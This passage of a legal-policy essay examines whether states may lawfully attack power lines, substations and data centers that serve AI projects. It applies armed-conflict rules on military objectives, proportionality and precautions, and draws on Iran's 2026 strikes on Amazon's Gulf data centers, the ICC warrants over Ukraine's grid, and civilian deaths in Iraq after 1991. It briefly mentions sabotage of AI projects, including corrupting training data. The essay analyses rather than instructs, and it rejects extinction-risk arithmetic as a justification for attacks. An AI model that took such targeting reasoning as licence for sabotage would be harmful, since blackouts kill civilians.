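Measures low on the escalation ladder are easier to defend legally. Corn and Jensen think that many kinds of cyber sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train a model, would not count as force. Such sabotage might still violate the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Lawyers would probably disagree about whether a hack that only opened a utility's switches was force, because much would depend on the consequences. Wrecking a substation with explosives is plainly force, whether the substation serves one data center or a million homes.

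### When is a power facility a military objective?

An attack on another country's grid would also trigger the law of armed conflict. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another. From then on, the same rules bind the aggressor and the victim.

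Attackers may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. These definitions come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but all states must follow the same basic rules as customary law.

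Whether a data center is a lawful target depends on its current use and its purpose, meaning its intended future use. A site that analyzes military intelligence qualifies, but one that stores park rangers' personnel files does not, even if a defense agency employs the rangers. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a contract between the owner and an army isn't enough, because the building has to serve the military or be certain to do so later. A data center doesn't remain a target just because someone once trained a military model there, but Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept, says that a site still training a model for use in military operations could be a target.

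A company training a general-purpose model would usually fall outside this definition. A rival might fear that the company's government would turn the model into a weapon, but that fear is far from certainty, and under the prevailing view an attacker must treat an object as civilian if there is doubt. The United States interprets the first condition more broadly than most countries do, including objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports. Under that interpretation, a very profitable AI industry might qualify in a long war.

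In one hypothetical case, a transmission line serves only an AI site. In another, a substation supplies the same site and a city of a million people. If the site is civilian, an attacker may not target the line, and may not target the substation unless it also supplies something military.

If the site runs an army's targeting software during a war, the line contributes to military action by powering it, so the line probably qualifies as a military objective. The substation probably does too, because civilian use does not protect an object that meets the definition. A claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted similar reasoning in 2005. Ethiopia had bombed an unfinished Eritrean power station that was meant to supply a port city that had a naval base. The commission's majority held that power stations are usually important enough to a country's wartime needs to be military objectives,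 although one member dissented.

### Proportionality and precautions

The two cases differ under the next rule, which bars an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated.

Lawyers disagree about whether to count damage to the civilian part of a dual-use object, which serves both an army and civilians. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as wholly military and do not count such damage, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. The disagreement determines whether damage to a data center's civilian servers counts, but it matters less for a substation, because damage to the transformers is minor compared with the blackout's effects on the city. Under both views, the attacker has to count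 foreseeable deaths and injuries from the blackout.

Mere inconvenience does not count under either view. Lawyers have not settled whether losing a service counts if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Cutting off lights or internet for a million people might therefore not count, but a failed oxygen supply, like the one in Moore County, clearly would.

A peacetime blackout gives a rough idea of how many people would die. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the August 2003 outage in New York City, which lasted about a day, caused 90 extra deaths, or about 11 per million in a city of around 8 million. At that rate, a day without power would kill about 11 people in the hypothetical city. A longer outage would probably kill many more, especially in a heat wave or if the water supply failed, while a city with cooler weather and better emergency plans might have fewer deaths.

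The attacker must weigh those deaths against the military advantage, and backup power makes that advantage smaller. If the site has 48 hours of diesel, a one-day outage would leave its computers running while the city went dark. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that an attacker should ignore such redundancy when deciding whether a data center is a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that a data center can be a target even if its data exists elsewhere, but they consider the copies relevant to proportionality. The same approach should apply to generators. Damaging the shared substation would be hard to justify for a short interruption. It would be easier to justify if the site had no backup and the outage would stop an attack that was already killing people.

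A believer in catastrophic AI risk could object that this leaves out the main benefit. If the attack lowered the chance of human extinction by only one in 10,000, it would save

0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000

lives on average. By that arithmetic, almost any blackout would be acceptable. The legal rule does not work this way, because it counts only a military advantage, and only one that is concrete and direct. This may look perverse if the danger is real. But governments often overestimate threats, and any of them could justify almost any attack by multiplying a guess by the world's population.

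The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians less, so it could not lawfully damage the city's substation if disabling the dedicated line would achieve a similar advantage. It must warn civilians when circumstances permit and consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation. The draft treaty clause is weaker on this point because it requires states to minimize harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," and a military planner could interpret "mission requirements" broadly.

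Another rule protects objects that civilians need to survive, such as food supplies and drinking water installations. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, suggest it might also cover data centers whose software runs such services. The case for protecting a city's power supply is stronger, because the city's water pumps need electricity. However, the main treaty rule bans attacks meant to deny civilians these necessities, and a state targeting an AI project would say that was not its purpose.

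### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were the first known deliberate military attacks on commercial data centers. The drones hit the data center buildings rather than the grid. After a fire at the first site, Emirati authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon's data centers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, which cites Reuters. The authorities did this for safety and did not need to damage any electrical equipment.

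*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. EnterpriseAM reported at the time that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery service Talabat soon recovered, but the app and contact center of ADCB, a large bank, stayed down. Several affected companies had moved to Amazon data centers on other continents. At the end of April, 37 of Amazon's services in the Emirates were still disrupted, according to *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

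The damage was worse than Amazon had expected. Its Bahrain site was attacked again a few weeks after the first strikes, and the last reported strike was in early April, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It was still working on the other two zones. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach, according to a company statement in *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026).

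Iran also threatened other companies. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, which a news outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published on March 11. The list included sites belonging to Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle. According to the Modern War Institute, an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month after the first strikes, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. Stratheia traces the report of the Oracle strike to Iranian state media, so that damage is less certain than the damage to Amazon's sites.

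Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. A strike on March 11 hit one linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the army. According to CSIS, the strike disrupted soldiers' pay and, at least for a time, civilians' online banking.

Iranian state media said Iran struck the Amazon data centers to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker must establish that role before striking. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but no public evidence shows that it used these data centers, and the military usually has to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. If no armed force was using the data centers or was almost certain to use them, the strikes were illegal attacks on civilian objects. If one was,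 the strikes might have been lawful, depending on what Iran knew and what harm it expected. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore give no final verdict.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. They see no sign that the data centers had a military role. Even if the centers had one, they doubt that attacking a mixed-use site could be lawful, because explosives cannot destroy only the military servers. Their first point seems reasonable, since an attacker is supposed to resolve doubts before it strikes and Iran has published no evidence. But proving a war crime would also require showing what the commanders knew and intended.

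A government that attacked a data center's power supply to stop a suspected AI project would have to know what the chips were doing, which would be difficult. A lawyer told The Intercept that even cloud companies may not know exactly what runs in their buildings. The attacker would also find it hard to predict which hospitals or water utilities relied on the servers.

The strikes have made governments and companies think about defense. Emily Harding of CSIS wants the United States to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. If Washington adopted that policy, disabling the power supply of an American AI company's site abroad could lead to a conflict with the United States as well as the host country. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), the head of the power company Constellation wondered who would insure a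 $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out.

### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

International judges have examined attacks on a power system much more closely than attacks on data centers. In March 2024, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian officers, Sergei Kobylash of the air force and Viktor Sokolov of the navy. In June it issued warrants for former defense minister Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. All four warrants concern missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity infrastructure between October 2022 and March 2023, the first winter of the campaign.

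The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the men were responsible for two war crimes, directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians, and for the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. They accepted that some of the power plants and substations may have been military objectives, but considered the expected civilian harm from attacking those clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

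That finding matters for the shared substation because a commander could answer the first charge, but not the second, by showing that the substation supplied a military AI site. The warrants concern a long campaign across a whole country in winter, so they do not make every attack on a grid a crime. A warrant also requires much less proof than a conviction, and Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction.

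The conflict that worries MAIM's supporters most is between the United States and China. Neither country is a member of the International Criminal Court, so the court would normally have no jurisdiction if one attacked the grid inside the other's territory. It could prosecute an attack on a data center in a member country, such as Japan or the United Kingdom.

### Iraq after 1991

The worst documented harm from losing electricity in war occurred in Iraq. During the Gulf War of January and February 1991, the American-led coalition destroyed or disabled most of the country's power stations. The Harvard Study Team, a group of doctors, public health researchers and lawyers, visited that spring and found that generation had fallen to less than 4% of its prewar level by the end of the war and had recovered to only a little over a fifth by May.

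The researchers found that without power, treatment plants could not purify enough water and pumps could not deliver it. Sewage pumps also stopped, so waste backed up into streets and flowed untreated into rivers that people drank from. As a result, gastroenteritis, cholera and typhoid spread. Hospitals had trouble treating the patients because they lacked reliable power, clean water and refrigeration for vaccines and medicines.

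American planners wanted to limit the damage so that Iraq could restore power fairly soon after the war. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, found that the attacks did more lasting damage than the planners had intended. A government that meant to cause a short, repairable outage could make the same mistake.

Estimates of the deaths differ widely. In 1991 the Harvard team forecast that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the following year from the delayed effects of the crisis. Ascherio and colleagues later reported a household survey in *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (1992). Interviewers visited 271 groups of households in August and September 1991 and recorded births and deaths among 16,076 children. Mortality among children under five was 3.2 times as high after the war began as before it, which implied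 about 46,900 extra deaths between January and August.

The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte (1993) included adults and estimated that 111,000 civilians died in 1991 from the war's effects on health, about 30 times the roughly 3,500 killed directly by the fighting.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of losing electricity. Iraq had been under trade sanctions since August 1990, which made food, medicine and spare parts scarce. After the war, the government crushed uprisings in the north and south, and huge numbers of people fled. The survey's regional results suggest that the crackdown and flight mattered a great deal. Child mortality rose to 5.3 times its earlier level in the north and 3.4 times in the south, but only 1.7 times in Baghdad. If the loss of electricity had been the main cause everywhere, a large city that depended on powered water and sewage systems should have suffered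 at least as much as the countryside. But Baghdad may also have received repairs and supplies sooner, so the comparison cannot separate the causes.

Later research undermines estimates of hundreds of thousands of child deaths in Iraq over the 1990s. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, compared surveys made before and after Saddam Hussein's government fell. They concluded that the government had manipulated a well-known 1999 survey and that child mortality had not risen greatly during the sanctions years. Their finding is weaker evidence about 1991, because averages over several years can hide a brief peak.

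If the loss of electricity caused only a tenth of the deaths in the 1992 survey, it still killed nearly 4,700 children in eight months. Damage to one substation should do far less harm, because neighboring areas would still have power and could send generators, clean water and repair crews. Iraq had lost almost its entire grid and could not easily import what it needed. A campaign to cut off hundreds of AI sites would come closer to the Iraqi case, and its planners could not plausibly claim that they were unable to foresee the effects on water and health.

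### What remote siting and dedicated lines would change

Civilians would be safer if AI data centers shared less power equipment with them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for this reason, and developers already have a financial incentive to choose them. The Modern War Institute reports that 67% of new American data centers are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Some of the largest will also have dedicated transmission lines, and a proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station.

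States also have a legal duty to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Moffet and Travers think states should keep military computing in separate data centers, just as they shouldn't put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation. Separating the electricity supply would be a natural extension, because losing a line that powered only a military AI site would leave a city's homes, hospitals and water pumps connected.

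A dedicated line usually starts at a substation that other customers share, though. An attacker might damage that substation by mistake or because the line was better protected. The sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand could also disturb the wider grid, as the load losses in Virginia showed. Rural customers may have fewer alternative routes for power and live farther from a hospital. An outage affecting only a few thousand of them would endanger fewer people than a city blackout, but each person might be in more danger.

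Distance also does not protect people who use the data center's services. When Amazon's sites went down, even customers who lived far from the fires lost access to their banks. A site that trains models one month may run a hospital's software the next, so cutting a line that serves only one building can still affect people in several countries. Copies of those services at other sites would protect users better than any separation of the power supply.
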